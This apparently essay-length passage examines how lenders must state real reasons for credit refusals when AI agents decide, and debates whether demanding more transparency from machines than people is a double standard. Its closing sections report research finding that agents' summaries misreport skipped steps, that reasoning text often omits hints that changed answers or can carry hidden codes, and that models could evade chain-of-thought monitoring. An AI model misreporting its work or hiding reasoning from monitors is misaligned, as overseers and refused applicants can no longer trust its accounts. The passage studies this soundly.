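A general-purpose language model that reads a file and decides would presumably fit the judgmental row better. Regulation B defines a judgmental system as any method of evaluating applicants other than a statistically sound scoring system built on data about past applicants. The commentary's reference to "the person making the decision" is awkward for an AI agent. But the regulation's definition of a person includes corporations, so the bank could count as the one deciding, with the agent as its means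 of doing so.

Many agents would combine the two methods. Suppose the bank's agent runs the application through an ordinary scorecard, gets a passing result, then reads the file and refuses credit. The reasons must come from its reading of the file, even if the scorecard included the same factors. If the score fell in the grey band, the reasons must come from both stages. In the car loan example, exceeding the 45% debt ceiling does not mean automatic refusal, because the policy allows exceptions. If the agent treated the ceiling as absolute, the bank would in practice be refusing automatically and should give debt relative to income as a reason.

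A drawback of treating agents as judgmental systems is that the commentary suggests ways to select the principal reasons from a score, but not from a judgment. For judgments, it relies on the decision-maker to know which of the factors she reviewed mattered. An agent's log can prove that it never opened a document, which rules out any reason that depends on that document. But if the agent read every document, the log can't show which was decisive.

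### One scorecard, two main reasons

Even when every number is known, the main reason for a refusal can depend on the method used to find it. Suppose a lender scores three factors and refuses anyone with fewer than 120 points. An applicant gets 20 for income, 45 for job length and 10 for credit history, a total of 75. The lender compares her with two groups:

| | Income | Job length | Credit history |
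|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Her points | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Average for applicants who just passed | 35 | 50 | 40 |
| Her shortfall against them | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| Average for all applicants | 45 | 48 | 30 |
| Her shortfall against them | 25 | 3 | 20 |

The applicant's main problem is credit history when the lender compares her with people who narrowly passed, but income when it compares her with all applicants. The CFPB expressly allows both comparisons, along with any other method that produces substantially similar results to either one. The lender can calculate the averages while developing the scorecard or while using it, so a change in who applies could change the main reason for refusing an identical applicant.

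Anyone can check the card by hand, so this disagreement does not come from a black box. One comparison measures how she falls short of people who narrowly succeeded, and the other measures how she falls short of applicants in general. Nothing else about the card determines which of the two results is the true main reason.

Some reasons would still be wrong. Job length comes last in both comparisons, so a letter that gave it as the main reason would be wrong. A letter that gave frequent house moves as a reason would be false, because the card does not score them. The lender can also test what would have changed the result, which is more useful than either ranking to someone planning to apply again. She would still fail with 105 points if only her credit history score rose to 40, or with 90 if only her income score rose to 35. With both improvements she would have exactly 120 and pass.

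In a case this small, the lender can avoid the problem by listing both income and credit history. With 20 factors and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison may determine whether a factor appears in the letter. A lender that could switch comparisons from case to case could also pick the reason least likely to draw a complaint. A sensible lender would choose one method in advance, apply it to everyone and record it with the scorecard. Without that record, an experienced outsider could check every number in the file and still not know why income came first in the letter.

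### Getting reasons out of a complex model

On a scorecard, each factor adds its points separately. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so lenders need a further calculation to estimate how much each factor contributed. Several common methods involve changing the inputs and measuring the effect on the output, but they differ in how they make and count the changes.

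For example, a simplified model might refuse anyone with 35 or more risk points. High debts add 30 points. A short time in the job or a thin credit file adds nothing alone, but the two together add 40. An applicant with all three problems has 70 points, so the model refuses her.

One approach is to remove each problem in turn. Removing the debts lowers her total by 30, to 40. Removing either the short job or the thin file lowers it by 40, to 30. By this measure, the short job and the thin file each matter more than the debts.

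Another approach uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. It adds the problems one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increase each one causes. Debts always add 30. The short job adds 40 if the thin file is already there and nothing otherwise, so it averages 20. The thin file averages 20 for the same reason, so debts now come first.

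Both calculations are correct, but the difference matters to the applicant. If she pays off her debts, she will have 40 points and be refused again, whereas if she stays in her job longer, she will have 30 and pass. A respectable method would support a letter that gave only her debts as the principal reason, but that letter would lead her to fix the wrong thing. A third approach, which searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, would avoid this mistake. However, there may be several such changes, and applicants can't act on some of them, such as becoming ten years older.

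Factors in real models often move together, as income and rent do, so changing one while holding the other fixed can create an applicant unlike any in the model's training data. The results also depend on the starting point for comparison, as they did with the scorecard.

A language-model agent's refusals are even harder to explain because its input is documents instead of a row of numbers. The bank can still run a similar test by changing a figure in the credit report, giving the agent the file again and seeing whether the refusal stands. It may need several runs, because the same agent can give different answers to the same file. Asking the agent for its reasons would be much less work, but whether a language model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its decision is a separate dispute.

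### The guidance on AI and what remains of it

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB addressed complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the many agencies that enforce consumer finance law. Under Circular 2022-03, lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022) noted that this applied even to "black-box" models whose reasons the lender itself could not identify.

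The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) considered whether lenders using AI could rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. The CFPB concluded that they could not if the listed reasons failed to reflect the real ones. For example, if a model refuses someone because of what she buys with her credit card, a lender that ticks the nearest box, perhaps "insufficient income", has given her a false reason.

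Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were part of a mass withdrawal that also covered guidance on subjects such as overdrafts and medical debt, and the CFPB gave three general reasons for it in the Federal Register (2025). It wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it needed less guidance because it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on documents that were generally non-binding. In the same notice, the CFPB complained that much of the guidance went beyond the law, but it did not single out either circular. It also described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

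The withdrawal changed less than it might appear to. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, and the commentary still requires those reasons to describe the factors actually considered or scored. A lender that cannot explain its model's refusals is therefore still in difficulty, as it was before 2022. NCLC (2025), a US consumer law centre, also advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. Applicants lost some assurance that the CFPB would act against lenders who send false reasons, but other federal agencies and the states can still enforce consumer finance law. Some states have gone further, including Colorado, which has its own disclosure duty for automated decisions.

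The sample forms also remain in Appendix C to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces. Under the appendix, "proper use" of the main forms satisfies the duty to give reasons, and lenders may also design their own forms. Ticking an untrue reason does not seem like proper use, so the argument in Circular 2023-03 probably still holds without the circular.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changes the rules on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The amendments took effect on 21 July and did not change the duty to send notices or give reasons.

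Disparate impact is the principle that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that. The CFPB removed it from its ECOA regulation and stated that ECOA does not recognise it. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) describes the change as the loss of a tool for finding unintended bias. Lenders' paperwork for each refusal is unchanged, but regulators have one less reason to look for patterns across thousands of refusals. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the change in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

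Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, said in 2023 that the risks of AI in lending grow when a bank cannot understand how a model's inputs lead to its decisions (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies that lead to unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A proxy is a factor that stands in for another, such as an applicant's race.

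An accurate notice would not reveal that a factor is a proxy. "Rental history" may be exactly what the model used, but the lender doesn't have to explain why it counted, and the applicant can't see that it disadvantages people like her more than others. Only a comparison of many files could show that, so the loss of disparate impact is more serious for lenders' models than for any single letter.

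PYMNTS also points out that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rental history. If it came in a consumer report that contributed to the refusal, the lender must name the company that supplied the report. A loan officer usually orders such reports from a few familiar suppliers. An agent with access to many databases might find the same history in several places, so its log should record each fact and its source. Otherwise the bank could give the right reason for the refusal but be unable to tell the applicant whom to ask for a correction.

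### Thin letters and the models behind them

Even an accurate notice tells an applicant little. The woman whose credit report wrongly included a $300 monthly debt might get a letter giving "debts in relation to income" as the reason. The letter would comply even if it left out her ratio, the bank's limit, the debts the bank counted and the fact that a manager could have made an exception. The bank might not give her even the stated reason unless she asks for it.

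People have been writing credit refusal letters for decades, and an agent could easily match them, so requiring only the same letter would be a low standard. A stricter notice could include the figures the lender relied on and the change that would have reversed the decision. Lenders would object that applicants could use these details to manipulate the system, and with some scoring models they might be right. The objection is much weaker for a debt ratio that the lender calculated from the applicant's own pay slips and credit report. The argument for more detail also applies to letters from loan officers.

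Still, a lender has to do more than send a letter. It can't truthfully name the principal reasons for a refusal unless it can find them, so the duty to give reasons limits which models it may use. Circular 2022-03 made this point, but it follows from Regulation B alone. If a model predicts defaults slightly better than other models but gives the bank no dependable way to tell why it refused someone, then under Regulation B the bank should not use it to refuse credit.

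It is less certain how much this limits lenders in practice. Methods such as Shapley values can produce a ranked list of factors for almost any model that takes a fixed set of inputs. The duty would exclude hardly any of these models if regulators accept any such list, but many if they demand evidence that the listed factors drove the decision. The commentary allows different scorecard comparisons, which supports the lenient reading, but it also requires the actual reasons, which supports the strict one. A reasonable middle course would let the lender choose its method but require it to test the results on real refusals.

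To run such a test on the car loan, the bank takes files that the agent refused, citing debts, lowers the debts in each until the ratio is 40%, and runs the files again with everything else unchanged. If the agent now approves most of them, the letters were probably right. If it still refuses them, the bank has been giving applicants the wrong reason and should stop using the agent for refusals until it finds the real one. The bank could not have run this test on the loan officer, who would remember the files.

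## Whether asking more of machines is an unfair double standard

The bank never tested its loan officer by giving her altered files, so it could fairly ask why its agent should have to pass such a test. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) makes a widely cited version of this complaint. The paper focuses on transparency, meaning how far others can find out why a decision-maker decided as it did, and covers files and logs much less. But if it is unfair to demand more transparency from machines than from people, it may also be unfair to demand fuller records.

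### People are opaque too

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to attack it. In slightly simpler words, it runs:

1. Opaque AI systems, whose inner workings nobody can follow, are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then people who want opaque AI to be more transparent are making a mistake.
3. So those people are making a mistake.

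The case for the first premise starts from how little human decision-makers can reveal about their reasoning. A deep-learning system works out its own method from data, and its builders can't say in advance how it will treat a new case. But a judge or a loan officer can't show how her brain reached a decision either. She gives a few sentences of explanation, usually naming one decisive factor out of three or four, though hunches and first impressions may have strongly influenced her. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed young applicant than an unshaven one, which no officer would give as a reason in a memo.

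The second premise rests on the fact that people accept such reasons anyway. If a friend stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that explains her evening, and describing her neurons would add nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of AI decisions to stay at a similar level. A car insurer, for example, could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

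One target of Zerilli and colleagues was a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee opposed using any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. For some systems, this might mean a delay until better methods arrived. Zerilli and colleagues object that human decision-makers in law, medicine and finance could not meet that standard, and that the rule would keep AI out of the fields where it might help most.

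They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, rather than being lax for everyone. Parole decisions should get close scrutiny and web page rankings little, whether a person or a machine makes them. They allow an exception if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, when a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified to get the best out of it. That was a distant prospect for many tasks in 2019 but is much closer now.

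Another objection is that a bank can dismiss a bad loan officer but can't punish software. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need the threat of punishment because they have motives to act badly, and machines don't. This answer is less convincing when the deployer has such motives. A bank may save money if its agent closes difficult files quickly, and it can write that preference into the agent's instructions.

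### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the best-known evidence for human opacity. It reviews experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour and also asked them what they felt. In one, subjects who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up at slides that came before an electric shock, but not at pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these subjects went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but didn't think they were a heartbeat. They had apparently inferred that snakes didn't scare them much, but when asked how frightened of snakes they were, they gave answers that showed no sign of this inference.

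Nisbett and Wilson list 31 experiments that measured both behaviour (or bodily reactions) and what people reported. In 21 of them, the reports showed no significant effect. Only two studies had published the correlation between the two measures, and both found none. Three other research teams that still had their data supplied the correlation on request, and it was close to zero each time.

These results concern people who did not notice a change in themselves. Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with shoppers is closer to the problem of a misleading memo. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, they asked passers-by to judge items of clothing laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the right-most item far more often than chance would predict. None mentioned its position, and virtually all denied that position had mattered when asked directly. They came up with other reasons for their choice.

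Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for their reasons often look for a plausible cause and report that, instead of consulting a memory of how they decided. The report will be right when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. If they are right, a loan officer's memo is probably reliable when the decision rested on a debt ratio of 48%, and least reliable when it rested on the applicant's clothes.

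*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes another set of experiments, by Johansson and colleagues, in which people defended choices they had never made. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces in photographs. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and gave sincere explanations.

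Choosing between faces or clothes is very different from assessing credit files, and the participants in those experiments had no written policy to apply and little to lose. People did better in recent research on choices with several factors. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies in which participants chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used computer models to infer each person's process from their choices. People often described their own process correctly, and more accurately than informed observers did.

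The clothing experiment has also been criticized. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that it does not test introspection about a decision, because an item's position was a cause acting on the shopper's decision process and introspection could reveal only the process itself. This argument may defend introspection, but it does little to help a refused applicant. If her place in the pile affected the result, the memo is misleading even if the officer could not have known.

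The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than the one the argument depends on. People can be badly wrong about why they made a choice, especially when the cause is one they wouldn't think of or wouldn't like to admit. Peters points out that Zerilli and colleagues move from "frequently mistaken" to the much stronger conclusion that human decisions are no more transparent than AI decisions.

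Bonezzi and colleagues think many people ask more of machines partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Young (2022) describes their experiments for the British Psychological Society in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made*. Online participants read about an expert or an algorithm that had to predict reoffending, find disease in a scan or choose whom to hire from a video interview. They said they understood the expert's process better. Another group had to explain how the decision would be made before rating their understanding. Their ratings were lower for both, but the drop was larger for the expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared.

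Two follow-up experiments suggest that people project their own thinking onto other people. Telling participants that laypeople could easily judge the risk of reoffending made them more confident that they understood the expert, but not the algorithm. Asking them to think about how they differed from a radiologist made them less confident that they understood the radiologist, but the same exercise with an algorithm had no such effect.

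These findings help explain the demand for transparent AI, but they don't refute it, because people can want a sensible rule for a bad reason. Bonezzi's team also warns that strict standards for inscrutable but more accurate algorithms could harm society. As Young notes, this warning depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate, and their supporters would have to prove that for each kind of decision.

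### From the mind to the file

A shopper who cannot say why she chose the right-hand item can still write down which items she examined, in what order and when. An employer can require this kind of record from its staff, and has good reason to, because it cannot inspect their thinking. A bank, for example, keeps the pay slips and credit report behind a loan officer's decision so that a colleague can redo the calculation.

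A double-standard argument about records would therefore need two new premises, that agents already leave records at least as good as people's and that asking for anything better is a mistake. The first premise is true of the steps taken, which an agent's log covers far more fully than a person's memo does. It is still an open question whether agents record their reasons as well as people do.

Human records are a doubtful standard for agents because they are often poor, as studies of doctors' notes have found. Requiring an agent's notes only to match them would treat people and agents equally but leave the next doctor with a bad chart. If human records don't serve their purpose, it makes more sense to improve both people's and agents' records.

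Extra logging doesn't obviously wrong an AI agent, as it could a person. A loan officer would have a fair complaint if the bank recorded every call, draft and search she made. Privacy limits what an employer may reasonably collect about its staff. Software has no such claim to privacy, although the applicants whose details appear in its logs do. The remaining concern is the burden on the deployer and its customers. A bank that objects to a stricter rule therefore needs to show that the extra records aren't worth that burden, which calling the rule a double standard doesn't do.

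Parts of Zerilli and colleagues' argument are convincing when applied to records. Few rejected applicants want a letter about a model's numerical weights. The principle that scrutiny should increase with the stakes is also sound. An agent that stops someone's benefits should leave a more detailed record than one that renews a library book, and the same applies to humans doing those jobs.

They also give a reason to distrust a completed form. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if she gave a reason, even if it was only that she had to make copies. A reviewer who checks only that there is some text under the heading "reasons" may accept an equally empty explanation.

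A file can also explain the system instead of a single decision. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019) propose in *Transparency As Design Publicity* that deployers explain an algorithm as a product made for a goal and give a measure of how far it achieves that goal. They worry that explanations added after each decision can mislead the public. The bank could state that its agent exists to turn down loans the borrower probably won't repay, and publish how often it gets this wrong. That would help a regulator, but it would not tell the applicant that her credit report still listed a debt she had cleared.

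### Familiar errors and strange ones

Hill is willing to grant that people are as opaque as machines, but he thinks what matters is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes are. Human minds evolved slowly in similar surroundings, so their hidden processes are much alike, whereas AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and have different goals.

Hill's most dramatic example, familiar from the literature on existential risk, is an AI that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No human would choose that, however unclear her motives. An AI that could give ordinary-sounding reasons for its choices would be more alarming, because the reasons would hide the danger. On a more practical level, Hill worries that AI may find new ways to discriminate and to conceal it. Showing that humans are biased too does not answer this worry, because people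 discriminate in fairly predictable ways.

Hill's standard doesn't single out machines as such, since he would not trust humans either if they were as varied and fast-changing as AI. He thinks there might be no relevant difference between AI and humans if there were only one kind of AI, it changed slowly, and people had watched it for a long time. This leaves room to relax the rules for a system with a long and well-studied record.

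"Uniform" overstates how consistent people are, though. Ten loan officers may treat the same file in several ways, while a bank that runs one version of a model in every branch may get more consistent decisions than its staff ever produced, at least until the vendor replaces that version, which can happen overnight. Hill also shows only that unfamiliar systems need more scrutiny of some kind. Testing an agent on thousands of files might reveal a new form of discrimination sooner than any explanation would.

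His point is more persuasive about records than about transparency in general. People who read human files fill the gaps from what they know about other people. If a loan officer writes that she "called the employer", a reader assumes that she let it ring, perhaps tried again the next day, and did not refuse the loan because nobody replied within an hour. Experienced doctors can guess that "all other systems negative" may mean that nobody asked. Readers have no comparable experience of a new agent, so its file has to include details that a person's file can safely leave out, such as how long it waited and which instruction made it stop.

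### What the builders can look up

Other critics of the double-standard argument share Zerilli and colleagues' premise that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Engineers can read, test and change much of an AI system's design, which nobody can do with a brain, so more transparency is feasible for the machine. People also choose how a machine works, so they are responsible for it in a way that they aren't for a colleague's mind. Together these points support a higher standard for machines as the default, though it can give way, for instance if it would block a powerful system that could bring a breakthrough.

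These critics cite the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the angle of the aircraft relied heavily on a single sensor. When that sensor failed and sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. An explanation based on beliefs and desires, in which the system "believed" the nose was too high and "wanted" to lower it, is accurate but leaves out what engineers needed to know, that one faulty sensor could bring down the plane. The argument covers cases like this, where a feature of the design explains the outcome and somebody could have changed it.

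The one-hour limit that led the hypothetical bank agent to refuse a loan is the same type of fault. A summary of the agent's "beliefs" would include that the application was incomplete but omit the useful fact that someone at the bank had written the limit into the agent's instructions. An auditor can find this only if the bank saved the instructions in force that day, along with the model version and the list of tools the agent could use.

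This reply applies to records more easily than the others do. Saving a page of instructions takes almost no effort, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works internally. A bank already does something somewhat similar for its human loan officers by keeping its lending policy and training materials, though it can't list everything that shaped an officer's judgement.

The same critics make a second argument, about systems whose workings cannot be put into ordinary reasons. They imagine an image classifier that takes in 1,200 pixel colour values. To tell whether a picture contains a dog, it might combine a few of these values into a formula, such as the seventh power of one divided by the cube of another. The classifier may be very accurate, but no belief such as "dogs have four legs" corresponds to the formula. Discovering that a bluer pixel would have changed the answer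 for one picture would not help with the next. An approximate explanation in everyday words might be wrong, and nobody could check it against the formula.

For such systems, deployers can only explain the design, at least until researchers find better methods. If this is right, a form with a heading for "reasons" encourages the deployer to make something up. An honest deployer would leave the heading blank, keep the record of the design and tests, and not use the system where the law requires specific reasons, as it does for credit. The implications are less clear for an agent built on a language model, because it can always produce fluent reasons, and only tests can show whether they reflect how it actually reached its decision.

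### A good reason in place of the real one

Some philosophers think transparency is the wrong aim. They argue that a patient or a borrower mainly needs to know whether a decision is correct and what makes it correct, and they call an algorithm that provides this information "justifiable". In their view, how the algorithm reached its answer is often irrelevant, because algorithms tend to work from proxies.

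Their main example is a man with advanced cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. Shared food is central to his culture, and he sees little point in living without it. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because his ethnic group correlates with such preferences. If he learned only that, he might well reject advice that was right for him. A second AI system, trained to argue for the first one's recommendations, could point out that chemotherapy would spoil the shared meals that matter so much to him. He and his doctor can judge that argument on its merits, even though the first system never used it. If the argument contains an invented fact or a bad inference, the doctor has a warning that the recommendation may be wrong.

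The same philosophers accept an uncomfortable consequence in lending. Suppose a banker refuses everyone with a credit score below 700, and her algorithm always gives a score below 700 as its reason for a refusal. The algorithm actually uses a threshold of 710 for Indian applicants, but none of them scores between 700 and 710. The philosophers regard the bank's procedure as fair because the banker herself applies 700 to everyone. If an Indian applicant with a score of 705 applied, the banker would see that the stated reason didn't fit and could approve the loan.

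This solution depends on the banker, because the argument concerns algorithms that make recommendations for a person to accept or reject. If an agent decides instead, the applicant with 705 gets a refusal and a plausible letter. The defenders of justifiability also want regular audits of whether the justifications are consistent, and these could still catch the error, but an audit may come months after she has bought a worse car.

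A justification can't replace the real reasons in a record that someone may need in order to contest a decision. Regulation B and *Goldberg* both require the real reasons. The justification could still go in the file under its own label, much as a nurse marks a dose "as reported by the patient". A supervisor deciding whether to reverse a refusal would want to know both what the agent had relied on and whether there were good grounds for the refusal.

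### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters thinks the comparison overlooks how stating a reason can change people's later decisions. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant for lack of experience, and the next day hires somebody who has even less. Her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than simply conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Because she expects this, she tends to bring her later decisions into line with what she said. Her stated reason can therefore come to explain those decisions even if it didn't explain the first one. Philosophers call this "mindshaping".

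Follow-ups to the switched-photograph experiment provide some support. When participants later chose between the same two faces again, they kept picking the one they had defended instead of the one they had originally chosen. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement, then told some of them, falsely, that their rating applied to the opposite claim. Many did not notice and defended the position they had supposedly taken. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

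Peters argues that people tend to act on the reasons they give, and that AI explanations lacked this effect. In the arrangement he describes, an opaque model makes the decision and a second model infers reasons for it but cannot change the first. Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending relies on ethnicity, and the second model names age because the two are correlated in the data. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. A human official who named age would at least tend to start using it. Peters does not conclude that people are always more transparent, and he knows of no study that directly compares how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

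The effect helps future applicants more than the first one. If the loan officer rejected an applicant for his unshaven face but wrote "short employment" in the memo, she may well apply the employment test consistently from then on, though that applicant still doesn't get his car loan.

Having to give reasons in public can also make decisions worse. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's claim that transparency leads people to hide their actual reasons and invent others for the public. When people do have to act on the invented reasons, they can end up pursuing the wrong goals. Nguyen's example is Charity Navigator, a website whose ratings pushed charities to cut their overheads. Low overheads look good to outsiders, but many experts think they are a bad measure of a charity, and the pressure left some charities unable to hire the right specialists.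 A loan officer might likewise stop making exceptions that her experience supports because she can't justify them to a stranger in a memo.

Written records should strengthen both effects, because a colleague can compare a new decision with an old memo more easily than with an old spoken remark.

### An agent that reads its own reasons

Peters assumes that the system explaining a decision cannot affect the system making it. This often fails for an AI agent built on a language model. The same model can write the memo and decide the next case, and the bank can have it read its earlier memos first. If the agent wrote in a March memo that four months in a job was too short, it can read that memo in May and apply the same standard to a similar file. Peters wrote only that AI systems "currently" could not do this.

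Unlike the agent, the loan officer remembers at least some of what she wrote and feels awkward about contradicting it. The agent starts each case with only what the bank supplies, so its past reasons can influence a new decision only if somebody arranges for that. A bank with 40,000 past refusals can't usefully give the model all of them, so a search step has to select a few. The agent may then follow the five memos it sees while contradicting a sixth that the search missed.

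An agent may also read a reason without following it. The bank could test this by giving the agent the same borderline file several times with an earlier memo that treats short employment as decisive, and several times with a memo that treats it as minor. If the decisions are the same, the old memos have no influence and Peters' objection stands. If the decisions follow the memos, the agent's stated reasons are regulating its later behaviour, which Peters thought only people's reasons did. The agent might even have an advantage, since a new version of the model can read its predecessor's memos, while a new loan officer may feel no duty to follow those of the colleague she replaced.

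An agent that follows its earlier reasons can also repeat a false one. If it treats its misleading memo about debts and short employment as a precedent, it may start refusing people with short employment whom the policy would have allowed. Participants in the photograph experiment similarly went on choosing a face they had first rejected. The memo would then be a better guide to the agent's behaviour, but the bank's lending would be worse.

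The bank has to keep the memo in the first applicant's file rather than delete it, because it is evidence of what the agent wrote when it refused her. The bank also has to attach a correction and remove the memo from the set that the agent consults for new cases.

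## Whether an agent's own account can serve as the record

A memo in the applicant's file doesn't prove that the agent did what the memo describes. Readers give a person's note some trust because of who wrote it. A doctor who writes a chart entry was in the room, signed the entry, and could lose her job or her licence if she made it up. The studies of hospital charts show how far notes still stray from what happened, but a colleague can ask the doctor what she meant.

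An agent's memo has less to support it than a person's. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that software companies built their checks around an author who stays available to explain a change. When an agent's session ends, no such author remains. Kainan and Hershman work for the software company JFrog and are proposing their own record format, but the point applies equally to a bank.

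The agent has one advantage over the doctor, who may write from memory hours after the visit. When the agent writes its memo, the results of its searches and calculations are usually still in the text the model is working from, so it should be able to describe them accurately. Researchers have begun to measure how often it does.

### Four traces of one refusal

An agent can leave four accounts of the same job. The harness, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, writes a log. The model writes reasoning text before it acts or answers. After the job it writes a summary, such as the memo in the loan file. The fourth account is the answer the agent gives if someone asks weeks later why it refused.

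| Trace | What writes it | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls | The harness, during the job | That the software recorded a search, message or status change at a certain time | Whether the log is complete, and why the agent acted |
| Reasoning text | The model, before it acts | That the model generated these considerations before the refusal | Whether they produced the refusal |
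| Summary | The model, after the job | What the agent reported to the bank | Whether the work took place |
| Later answer | A model, perhaps a newer version | How that model explains whatever documents the bank gives it | What happened at the time |

The log is the only one of the four that the model doesn't compose, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used it to check coding agents' summaries. Across 5,851 real sessions, the summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A second model, which had to infer the types of action the agent had taken from the summary alone, recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

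A short summary isn't a fault in itself, but the further the agent's work departed from its original plan, the more its summary tended to resemble that plan. If the loan agent planned to check the employer and then skipped that step, the memo might still include the check. A reader would most want an accurate account when the agent has departed from its plan.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false statements by having a language model compare each claim with the log. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 claims as supported, but the human check agreed on only 29 of those, so they drew no conclusions from the count. A bank that plans to have one model check another's memos should test the checking model first.

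### What reasoning text leaves out

An agent's reasoning text comes before its decision but can still be an incomplete record of its reasons. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. Each model answered a question without the hint, then with it. If the model switched to the option in the hint, the hint had presumably changed its answer, and a faithful explanation would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

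Young ran a similar test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

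These figures depend a good deal on the method. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which probably explains part of the rise in DeepSeek-R1's score from 39% to 74.8%. Classifying the same answers differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. This is a concern for an agent that reads its own earlier memos, because an old memo could influence a new refusal without appearing in the stated reasons.

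Young also searched the reasoning text and the final answer separately for words that referred to the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B model, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is crude, since it would count a passage that mentioned a hint only to dismiss it, but the gap is still large enough to matter to a lender. The bank's letter corresponds to the final answer, so the real reason for a refusal may be in reasoning text that the bank never saved.

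Saving the reasoning text would still not capture everything, because models do some of their work without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports an experiment in which models counted from 1 to 100 before answering instead of reasoning in words. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on one set of problems rose from 45.8% to 57%, although the numbers contained nothing about the problem, and several other models showed similar gains. A log of those numbers would accurately record what the model wrote but would not show how it reached its answer.

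Reasoning text can mislead in at least three ways, which *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) matches with different tests. First, a model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, which planted hints can reveal. Second, it may need to generate text in order to compute, even though the words don't describe the computation. Testers look for this by altering or removing parts of the text and seeing whether the answer gets worse. Third, the exact wording may carry a hidden code, in which case a paraphrase with the same apparent meaning should hurt performance. None of these tests detects all three problems, and no leading developer publishes a full set.

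The results that developers do publish are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's recent evaluations consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though its more powerful models do better. OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning text. OpenAI also says that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it instructed them to try. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible and informative.

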